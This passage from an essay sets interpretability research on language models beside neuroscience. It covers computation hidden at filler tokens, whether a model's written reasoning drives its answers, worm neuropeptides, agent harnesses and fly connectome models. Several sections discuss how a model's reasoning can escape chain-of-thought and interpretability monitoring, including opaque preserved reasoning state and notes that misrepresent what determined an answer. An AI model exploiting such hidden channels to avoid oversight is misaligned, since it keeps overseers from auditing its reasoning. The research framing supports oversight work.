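| "ring" | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 1) |

The first entry of each value stands for a coin and the second for a ring. The keys record which box each object is in. During the sentences about the weather, the head's query is (0, 0, 1). Without the division by √d, the three scores are 5, 0 and 0, so the first token acts as an attention sink and receives a weight of 0.987. The other two receive 0.0066 each, and the head's output is (0.0066, 0.0066).

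If the prompt had put the ring in the red box and the coin in the blue one, the two objects would swap keys, but this output would be exactly the same, so no probe of it could be used to determine which box holds the coin. At the end of the prompt, the query is (1, 0, 0) and the output is (0.987, 0.0066), so the model can answer "coin". With the objects swapped, the output would be (0.0066, 0.987).

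A real model has many heads, and some may carry the contents of the boxes forward through the sentences about the weather. But this isn't necessary, because a later query can still use the cache.

The cache's resemblance to silent working memory is limited. Synaptic strengthening fades within seconds, and a nonspecific input can reactivate the stored memory. Cache entries stay the same for as long as the model keeps them, and reading one requires a query that matches its key. Writing to the cache also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

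The keys and values in the cache are computed from the residual stream, so researchers could find the stored information with a probe at the word "coin" or with an attribution graph, which includes features at earlier positions. Only a method limited to the current position will miss it. Anyone with access to the model can read the whole cache, but much of it may be irrelevant to the question at hand. In DeepSeek V3, a large open model, the residual stream has about 7,000 numbers at each of some 60 layers. Over 1,000 tokens, that is about 420 million numbers to search.

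### Computing on meaningless tokens

Models can also use earlier positions to work something out before they answer. The clearest demonstrations use filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. The dots carry no information about the question, but the model still runs all its layers at each one and caches the results.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a four-layer transformer to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero, adding each digit separately and keeping only the last digit of each total. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both totals end in 0. On lists of 12 items, the model scored 66 per cent when it had to answer at once, which was close to guessing, and 100 per cent when dots came before the answer. Each dot position could add one pair of items and check for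 a third that completes the sum, so that the answer position only has to read the results.

The model learned this only when its training also included examples with the pair sums written out. Training on dots alone left its accuracy at about 71 per cent. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler.

More recent models often do benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without filler such as "1 2 3 …" after the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models in a similar way. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied open models, whose activations they could examine.

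| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with 5 to 7 operations | Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | Greenblatt |
| Fairly easy competition problems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | Greenblatt |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Adding a number to a recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% | Brauer and colleagues |
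| Adding two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Systems of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% | Brauer and colleagues |

The gains depend on the model, the task and the filler. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, filler did not significantly help DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4.1, and it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent. Repeating the problem ten times instead of adding filler raised Gemini's score to 68.3 per cent. Some newer models hardly need filler on tasks like these; GPT-5.5 scored 99.8 per cent without it on Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems.

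A higher score does not prove that the model worked on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues blocked those positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, filler still helped, although no information about the question could have reached the filler positions. The filler may have helped by changing how attention was distributed or the distance between tokens.

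### Finding what the dots hold

Brauer and colleagues have much more direct evidence for their tasks. They had DeepSeek V3 add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and applied the logit lens to the residual stream at each dot. The first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

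They then tested whether the model used the information stored at the dots. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the atomic number of carbon plus 93. They replaced the cached keys and values at one question's dots with those from the other question's dots, and left the rest of the cache unchanged. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer outright in 13 per cent of cases. The model could still attend to the original question, which may be why most answers did not switch completely.

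For sums of two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens had often found the first number produced 93 per cent of the effect of transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions did little. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to move a memory's synaptic trace from one trial to another.

An auditor would not know which numbers to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the dots and asked another language model what the first model had been computing. It identified the right intermediate values in 82 to 94 per cent of the examples that the first model had answered correctly. Some of this success depended on clues such as the names of elements. The systems of equations contained no such clues, and the right number was already among the top two in 82 per cent of DeepSeek V3's examples.

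These tasks were easy to audit because each intermediate result was a number or a word. The logit lens would miss anything in the little-read directions that Cancedda examined. It would also work poorly on anything without a single name, such as an intention to deceive. Outside researchers cannot apply the method to Claude, Gemini or GPT because the companies do not release those models' activations.

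### Written reasoning

Dots let a model do more work in parallel, but they do not let it carry out a longer chain of steps. If a result forms in layer 40 at one dot, only layers above 40 can read it at later positions. Once the model writes the result as a token, the next forward pass can use it from the first layer. A model that reasons in text before answering, a process known as chain-of-thought reasoning, can therefore carry out computations too long for a single pass.

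Each reasoning step a model writes leaves both readable words and cached keys and values at those words. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, separated their effects in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model had to follow a chain of two to six made-up facts and write down the result of each step. They replaced the activations at one step's words with those from a run in which that step had a different result. The text still showed the original result, but the final answer followed the replacement in 76.9 per cent of cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when they put the same activations at a random position elsewhere.

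Editing the written result instead changed the final answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing, the usual test, overstates how much models rely on the steps they write. But the gap may also arise because they replaced activations at layer 8, so the cached keys and values in the earliest layers still came from the original word, whereas an edit changes them in every layer. The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B are stronger grounds for concern. Its final answer followed the replacement in 68 per cent of cases with two steps but only 30 per cent with six, so its written steps seemed to matter less as the problems got harder.

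### Which sentences matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of individual sentences in three ways. They studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

They mainly used resampling. They let the model continue 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in place of the original sentence. If the final answers differ a lot between the two sets, the sentence matters. They also looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence, so that later positions could not read its entries in the cache, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

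One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, so the leading digit takes only three, and the correct answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply. An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed this because sentence 13 contained a plan but not yet a result.

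Sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt generally mattered more than those that carried out calculations. However, the results from resampling and blocking attention agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a simpler measure, which they call a step's advantage:

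advantage = chance of reaching the final answer with the step − chance just before it

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about whether it had made a mistake. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent because it led the model to a wrong sign in a point's coordinates. Language models that read such solutions identified the important steps better than chance but scored far below the best achievable. Training a model for this task helped a good deal on solutions with wrong answers but much less on those with right answers.

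A step with no advantage may still be necessary. If the model always does a certain multiplication next, its chance of success is the same before and after that step, even if it could not answer without the result. The same problem affects another of Du and colleagues' findings, that turning on the thinking mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised from 24 to 61 per cent the share of responses with a high chance of success throughout. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each resampled continuation includes all the reasoning still to come, so the model may instead be reliable at working out the answer in writing.

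Removing a step can also mislead researchers. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often reached the right answer even after researchers altered an important step, apparently because other steps contained the same information. In such cases, the steps behave like the inputs to the OR unit in the first section.

### Reasoning without text

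In an ordinary model, only a token returns to the first layer. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so each one carries at most 17 bits, although the model computed it from a vector of about 7,000 numbers. Some newer designs loosen this restriction. In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed feeding a model's last hidden vector back in as the next input. Looped models run the same layers several times before producing a token. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in special tokens with no meaning in ordinary language.

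Feeding vectors back and looping both allow longer chains of steps than dots do, but they produce no text, so there are no sentences to resample. In a looped model, researchers also need to identify both the layer and the loop in which a computation happened, since the same layer may do different work on each loop.

Someone with the model's parameters could still record every vector and swap vectors between runs, as Brauer and colleagues did with the cache, but would probably find it harder to know where to look. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared in the residual stream just before the model wrote it down, so the text showed roughly where each step took place.

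## Signals outside the wiring diagram: neuropeptides and scaffolding

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best test of how much a wiring diagram can explain, because biologists have had a complete one since the 1980s. In 2023, a group at Princeton University found that the diagram poorly predicted how the rest of the nervous system responds when one neuron becomes active, partly because some signals bypass the synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift through tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor.

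As explained in the first section, a forward pass has no undiscovered channel of this kind. But when a model runs as an agent, information also passes from one forward pass to another through files, tools and other models, which aren't shown in diagrams of the network's layers.

### One neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, engineered worms whose neurons become active under a focused beam of light and glow more brightly when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

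By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs (6 per cent) were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. Such a signal may pass through several neurons. As expected from the wiring diagram, responses were most likely between neurons joined directly by synapses and became less likely with each extra step. However, many directly joined pairs reliably showed no response.

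To find out what the wiring predicts, the researchers simulated signals travelling along every path in the diagram. They took the strength of each connection from the anatomy and used gene expression to estimate whether it excites or inhibits. The pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but the predicted sizes were badly off. The researchers scored them with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

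Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The predictions from anatomy scored below zero, even after the researchers chose the best overall scale for them.

The diagram might still have contained all the right connections, but the simulation might have used the wrong strengths. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the recordings, using only the connections in the diagram. Agreement improved but remained poor.

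They then tested mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. If those chemicals contributed to the mismatch, the wiring diagram should describe the mutants better than it describes normal worms. It did, but the fit was still poor, so those chemicals explain only some of the mismatch.

The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak. The simulation predicted that stimulating RID would not affect three other types of neuron. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants they responded weakly or not at all. The three also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

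Randi and colleagues searched the atlas for more pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. They found 53, probably an undercount because the search misses pairs that also communicate through synapses. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as those between other pairs, and some neuropeptide signals took less than a second. These speeds conflict with the usual view of neuropeptides as slow background modulators. OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026), a plan for adding neuropeptides to a simulated worm, still adopts that view.

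The engineered worms in this experiment moved at a fifth of normal speed or less, so their nervous systems may not have been working normally. Stimulating neurons one at a time also can't reveal a neuron that responds only when two others are active together, as *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out. This is the same problem as with the AND unit.

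### A map of possible signals

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne et al., 2023) maps where neuropeptide signals could go. It links one neuron to another if the first expresses the gene for a neuropeptide, the second expresses a receptor that this neuropeptide activates in laboratory tests, and the two are close enough. Even under a conservative distance limit, 34 per cent of all possible links were present, compared with only 2.5 per cent for synapses. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky et al., 2016) had already reported a similar result for monoamines, a group of chemicals that includes serotonin and dopamine. Of 1,940 possible monoamine links, 96 per cent had no matching synapse or direct electrical connection.

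Roughly two-thirds of the neuron pairs that share a synapse also have a neuropeptide link (1,522 of about 2,300). These pairs account for only about 5 per cent of all neuropeptide links, but that figure exaggerates how separate the two networks are. With so few synaptic pairs, it could not have exceeded about 7 per cent.

A link on this map shows that a signal is possible, but not that it has any effect. For example, neurons in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, have few synapses with the rest of the nervous system, yet each type gets at least 90 per cent of its incoming neuropeptide links from outside the pharynx. If most of those links carried strong signals, the pharynx would not behave as a separate unit.

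Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, grouped the neurons in the Princeton atlas by how they influence one another. The neurons of the pharynx formed their own group, as they do in the wiring diagram. Elsewhere the groups did not match those in the wiring diagram, and the neurons with the most influence were mostly not those with the most synapses. The atlas followed each response for only 30 seconds, so it would have missed slower effects of neuropeptides on the pharynx.

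### The same wiring with better weights

Andrew Leifer, who led the Princeton work, and his colleagues have since produced the best evidence on the other side. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that can use only the connections in the wiring diagram but learns their strengths from recordings. For worms left out of the training data, the correlation between the model's predictions and the measured responses of individual neurons was 92 per cent as high as the correlation between recordings from different worms.

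The model performed much worse when the researchers shuffled the wiring diagram, and adding connections missing from the diagram did not help. Different scoring explains part of the contrast with the 2023 result. R² counts all variation between worms as error, whereas the newer measure reflects only how close the model comes to the best performance the data allow.

In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Leifer says that "most signaling is happening along the wires". The new model supports this for the worm as a whole. It is weaker evidence about any particular signal, because a fitted model can reproduce the effect of a neuropeptide by strengthening a chain of synapses that ends at the same neuron. A cross-layer transcoder can likewise produce the right output through the wrong route. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, accepts that wireless signals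 may be very important for individual connections.

The mutants, which cannot release neuropeptides normally, can be used to test the model fitted to normal worms. If its signal paths are right, it should also predict the mutants' responses. If it instead routes RID's neuropeptide signals through synapses, it will predict strong responses that do not occur in the mutants.

Models of single behaviours need similar care. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulated 15 neurons using the known wiring and fitted weights, and reproduced the worm's switching between forward and backward movement. But the simulation also received the recorded activity of 112 other neurons as input, and that activity may already have reflected the effects of neuropeptides.

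### A search that no single pass performs

The part of the scaffolding that runs an agent step by step is often called the harness. According to *Phronix* (2026), the harness selects what enters the model's context at each step, runs the tool the model calls, and adds the result to the context before the next step.

Suppose an agent has to find the name "Marlow", which is at position 618 in an alphabetical list of 1,000 names. A file stores the lowest and highest positions where the name could still be. At each step, the harness reads the file and gives the model the name halfway between those positions, and the model outputs whether "Marlow" comes before it, comes after it or matches it. The harness then updates the file and starts a new call with no memory of the last one.

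| Call | Bounds in the file | Position shown | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 500 | Later |
| 2 | 501 to 1,000 | 750 | Earlier |
| 3 | 501 to 749 | 625 | Earlier |
| 4 | 501 to 624 | 562 | Later |
| 5 | 563 to 624 | 593 | Later |
| 6 | 594 to 624 | 609 | Later |
| 7 | 610 to 624 | 617 | Later |
| 8 | 618 to 624 | 621 | Earlier |
| 9 | 618 to 620 | 619 | Earlier |
| 10 | 618 to 618 | 618 | Match |

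Each answer removes at least half of the remaining names, so ten calls are always enough. In each call, the model only compares two names. Perfect attribution graphs for all ten calls would explain how it puts names in alphabetical order, but none would show the halving procedure, the bounds, or that a search is under way.

Changing the harness shows what it contributes. If the programmer made the harness show the names in order from the beginning, the model would make the same kind of comparison on each call, but finding "Marlow" would take 618 calls. If someone changed the file to "1 to 499" after the first call, the search would fail even though the model made no mistakes.

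In another design, the model might read the bounds, choose the next position and write the new bounds itself. The halving rule would then come from the model's weights, and an attribution graph might show some of it. The file would still store the search's progress between calls.

Scaffolding and neuropeptides both let parts of a system influence one another by routes missing from the standard diagram, but the resemblance does not go much further. Unlike a neuropeptide, which carries a signal, a harness can run any program, including one that performs most of the task. Scaffolding also acts between forward passes, whereas neuropeptides act while the neurons are firing. Finally, biologists had to discover neuropeptides, but the programmer already knows that the file exists.

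### What a better score shows

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must discover by trial and error, shows how much scaffolding can matter with a real model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the same model scored 38.3 per cent.

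The benchmark's organisers later tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The standard one let the model carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The other, built around OpenAI's own features, also preserved its reasoning state and summarised long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for several of the model's settings for reasoning effort:

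| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI-specific harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made a larger difference than reasoning effort, which hardly mattered in the second harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released later, reached 100 per cent with an OpenAI-specific setup.

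The weights were the same within each comparison, so the harness must have caused the differences. It may have done so only by keeping the model from losing conclusions it had reached in its own forward passes, not by working out the rules of the games. OpenAI's explanation is of this kind, since GPT-5.6 Sol had been working out each game from scratch after every action. But in the "Marlow" search, the harness supplied the search procedure. Both kinds of help raise a score, so we cannot tell from the score which occurred. The two harnesses also differed in how they kept reasoning and how they handled long histories, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

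It is easier to tell where a calculation happens when the agent runs code. In another harness, GPT-6 Astra could execute programs. It wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs that handled combat, predicted patrol movements and checked its predictions against the screen. The model designed the search but the computer carried it out, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A small open model also played by writing and running Python, and it won ARC Prize's first milestone competition for ARC-AGI-3.

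Scaffolding can also assign roles within a team of agents. Suppose three copies of the same model work on software together, and each leaves the security checks to the others. The harness then makes one copy the safety lead, and that copy starts checking.

An agent's role comes from the text it receives, so the role can change while the weights stay the same. An accurate explanation of how the model behaves alone could therefore fail to predict what it will do in a team. But the change in behaviour would not show that responsibility is a computation between the agents, because the instruction might activate something in the safety lead's weights that would work equally well in an agent on its own. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same agent's activations with and without the role while keeping the other agents' messages fixed.

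Parts of the scaffolding may also interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) examines interference between planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-evaluation by testing all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Adding one part at a time to a bare model would miss any part that helps only alongside another, or that cancels another's benefit. With 20 parts, there would be more than a million combinations.

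### Looking inside a web agent

Most research still covers either the model or the scaffolding around it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) represents an agent as a sequence of states and actions and leaves the model's internal reasoning out of its equations. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability for agents, but the methods it teaches, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), were mostly designed for a single model.

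*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) applies such methods to an agent using live websites. At each step, the harness gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a list of the actions available on the page. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent were not on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, for example, the model tried to type into a search box that did not exist.

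The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Given one invented action and one valid one, the probe ranked them correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. So at least part of the decision was present before the model began to write.

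They had much less success in explaining where the decision came from. The best of many attempts to adjust particular attention heads and MLP layers corrected only 8.9 per cent of the invented actions, and they found no readable features in existing SAEs that guided these actions. The successful probe direction also lost much of its effect after a small change in how the harness listed the actions, which is a reason not to treat it as a general signal for "this action does not exist".

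The agent's history also complicated the test of whether the model relied on the list of actions. The researchers corrupted the list's activations on steps where the model had chosen correctly, but this changed the choice only when the list was the model's sole source. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, and the model could recover it from the record of its past actions, which was available only because the harness had copied it into the prompt. Either source was enough, as with the inputs to the OR unit.

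Comparing a good run with a bad one was difficult for a similar reason. Researchers usually explain a model's decision by swapping activations between two prompts that differ in one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by deleting the valid action the model had chosen, but the model then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases. A single different action could also put the agent on another page with another history, so that the two runs were no longer comparable.

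This evidence is valuable because the websites and failures were real. But the study examined one model making one decision at a time, and it treated the rest of the agent mainly as the source of the prompt. It did not trace how a choice at one step led to a failure several steps later. The model is also small by current standards, so larger models may fail for other reasons. Aghzal and colleagues recommend combining mechanistic methods with analysis of behaviour, which seems right, but nobody has yet explained a whole agent this way.

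### Is any of this hidden?

An interpretability researcher might reply that scaffolding is not a blind spot, because it consists of code and text that anyone with access can read. This is a good answer for the "Marlow" search, where a reader can understand the whole procedure from a few lines of code and follow every step in a log of the file. The worm's neuropeptides were much harder to find. When scaffolding is as simple as it is in this search, researchers can include it in the explanation and don't need a new kind of interpretability.

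The reply is weaker when some of what passes between calls is unreadable. ARC Prize's OpenAI-specific harness preserved a reasoning state that ARC Prize describes as "opaque" and could not see. The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent came with this state preserved. The state may contain only ordinary reasoning, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

Even the visible notes can be hard to follow. GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for the games, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize could interpret this entry by comparing it with the replay, where the numbers referred to coloured mechanisms on the screen. Interpreting the notes would be harder if an agent worked for days on a large codebase and left thousands of them. Notes can also misrepresent what determined the answer, as the model's written reasoning can.

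A more basic difficulty is that the effect of a text depends on the model that reads it. Both versions of Aghzal and colleagues' action list were readable, but no one could tell from the wording alone that a small change in format would weaken the steering. The sentence that appoints a safety lead is equally clear, and it does nothing until a model acts on it. We can read the scaffolding to learn what information was available to each forward pass, but we still need to look inside the model to learn what it did with that information.

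A related problem arises when a model summarizes a conversation that has grown too long, because later calls depend on what the summary kept. If the summary left out a warning, nothing in a later forward pass will show that the warning existed. A researcher would have to compare the summary with the original log, then study the call that wrote the summary to learn why the warning was left out.

Researchers could adapt the worm experiment to measure what each channel carries. They would change something the agent learns at one step, such as a price on a web page, and record which later actions change. Then they would repeat the test with one channel blocked, perhaps by hiding the agent's notes but keeping its conversation history. If the later actions no longer changed, the notes had carried the information.

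Agents are easier to study than worms in one respect, because researchers can restart them many times from the same saved state. But runs diverge, so researchers would have to compare many runs rather than match them step by step. That could be expensive with the strongest models, since one pass through ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-6 Astra cost at least $17,000. The test would also share a weakness with the search that found 53 pairs of neurons in the worm. If the agent had the price in both its notes and its history, blocking either alone would change nothing, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

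## When the simple account is enough: wiring-diagram models and the return to neurons

The biological cases so far are a biased sample, because overlooked mechanisms become famous only when they turn out to matter. To judge how common large blind spots are, we also need cases where researchers left out most of the detail and still made correct predictions. Some of the best examples come from models of the fruit fly's brain. In late 2026, several studies of MLP neurons made a similar argument about language models.

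### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used the fly's wiring diagram to simulate about 127,400 neurons, all following the same rule. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. The direction depends on which transmitter the firing neuron probably releases. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and otherwise its voltage drifts back to rest. The researchers did not train the model. They took nearly all its parameters from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

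They then activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. A living fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest part of the proboscis. MN9 fired in every simulation. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

For a broader test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to extend. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would do nothing, 4 caused some extension. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. However, only 14 types had any effect, so always guessing "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent. The more informative result is that the model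 found 10 of the 14, with one false alarm.

Some of its other predictions were hard to guess from the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that JO-CE would activate this neuron strongly and JO-F would not, and recordings from living flies showed the same. In the simulation, JO-F also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, although nobody has yet tested this explanation in flies. The model also correctly predicted that a type of taste neuron previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar.

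Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of their model's predictions against experiments, and 91 per cent agreed. The figure falls to 84 per cent if the 106 cell types are excluded. The model has no dendrites, electrical synapses, neuropeptides or internal states such as hunger.

Some of the model's errors point to these omissions. Activating or silencing a cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in real flies, but the model predicted neither effect. The researchers suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides. When they suppressed a neuropeptide-processing gene only in Usnea cells, the effect matched that of silencing the cells. The model also failed on some inhibitory neurons, because its neurons never fire without input and so there is often no activity to inhibit.

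Most of these tests checked only whether a neuron responds or a behaviour occurs at all, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate. Matching the worm atlas required predicting the sizes of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons, which is much harder. A wiring diagram can be good enough to trace a path from taste to movement and still be a poor guide to how strongly one neuron affects another.

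### Training a model of the fly's visual system

Wiring diagrams do not show how quickly each neuron responds or how strong its synapses are. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, estimated these properties by training a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from the fly's visual system. They assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, which left 734 unknown values. They trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity.

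They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with results from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was right about whether the cell responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types where experimenters had established the answer. Versions with random values for the 734 numbers also did well, so knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit is mostly enough to answer this question.

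Motion is a better test. T4 and T5 cells are the first in the pathway to respond to movement in a particular direction. The trained models predicted this, but the models with random values predicted it poorly. Models trained on the task but given only the connections between cell types, without the detailed wiring, also did poorly. Good predictions therefore required both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

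Even together, the wiring and the task did not always determine the mechanism. One kind of T4 cell prefers upward motion. In some of the 50 models this cell had the same preference, in others it preferred downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The three groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so a model could have the right wiring, perform almost as well and still work differently from the fly. A recording of this one cell type was enough to pick out the models that also had the correct responses in two of its main inputs.

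Lappalainen and colleagues modelled each neuron as a single point, except for a cell called CT1, which spans the whole visual area they modelled. Its parts act almost independently, so they represented it as many separate units. The point approximation was good for small cells, but they had to know enough biology to see where it would fail.

Interpretability researchers already have all of a model's numbers, so they don't need to fit missing ones. They have to decide what the activations mean and which ones an explanation can leave out.

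### Which biological details matter

Whittington and Dorrell's *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) offers a general reason why simple models might work. It distinguishes biological details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that support whichever algorithm it uses. In a computer, limited memory rules out some algorithms, whereas the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't restrict which algorithms can run.

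They point to theories that explain the behaviour of single neurons using only point neurons and synaptic weights. Examples include theories of how dopamine supports learning from reward and how a network tracks the direction an animal is facing. But they think a few biological details matter a great deal, especially that firing rates cannot be negative and that firing uses energy.

A small calculation shows the effect of these two details. Suppose two neurons have to represent two quantities, x and y, that vary independently between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one quantity, it must add 1 to avoid a negative rate. The rates are then x + 1 and y + 1, and their average total is 2. Now suppose the neurons represent the mixtures (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Each mixture can fall to −1.41, so each neuron must add 1.41, and the average total rises to 2.83. Saving energy therefore favours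 neurons that each represent one thing, but Whittington and Dorrell note that this depends on how the quantities vary together, so it does not rule out mixed selectivity.

The same argument gives some reason to expect readable neurons in artificial networks, but it applies only loosely to current language models. The gated neurons described earlier can have negative outputs, and their training does not directly penalize them for being active.

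Whittington and Dorrell guess that dendrites, astrocytes and other glia seldom determine which algorithm a brain uses. They think neuromodulators affect how neurons carry out an algorithm but not which algorithm it is. They offer these guesses reluctantly, mention exceptions such as neurons that compute with the precise timing of spikes, and call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Their examples are mostly theories that worked, so we can't tell from them how many equally simple theories failed.

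Their guess about astrocytes is compatible with the norepinephrine experiments. Norepinephrine weakens the synapse whether the receptor is on the neuron or the astrocyte, so a model of the circuit could work well with the receptor on the wrong cell. Someone designing a drug would still need to know which cell has the receptor. Similarly, an explanation of a language model might be good enough to predict typical answers but not to detect a rare, dangerous behaviour.

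### The 2026 case for neurons

If MLP neurons are readable after all, researchers can study them directly and avoid the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from SAE features.

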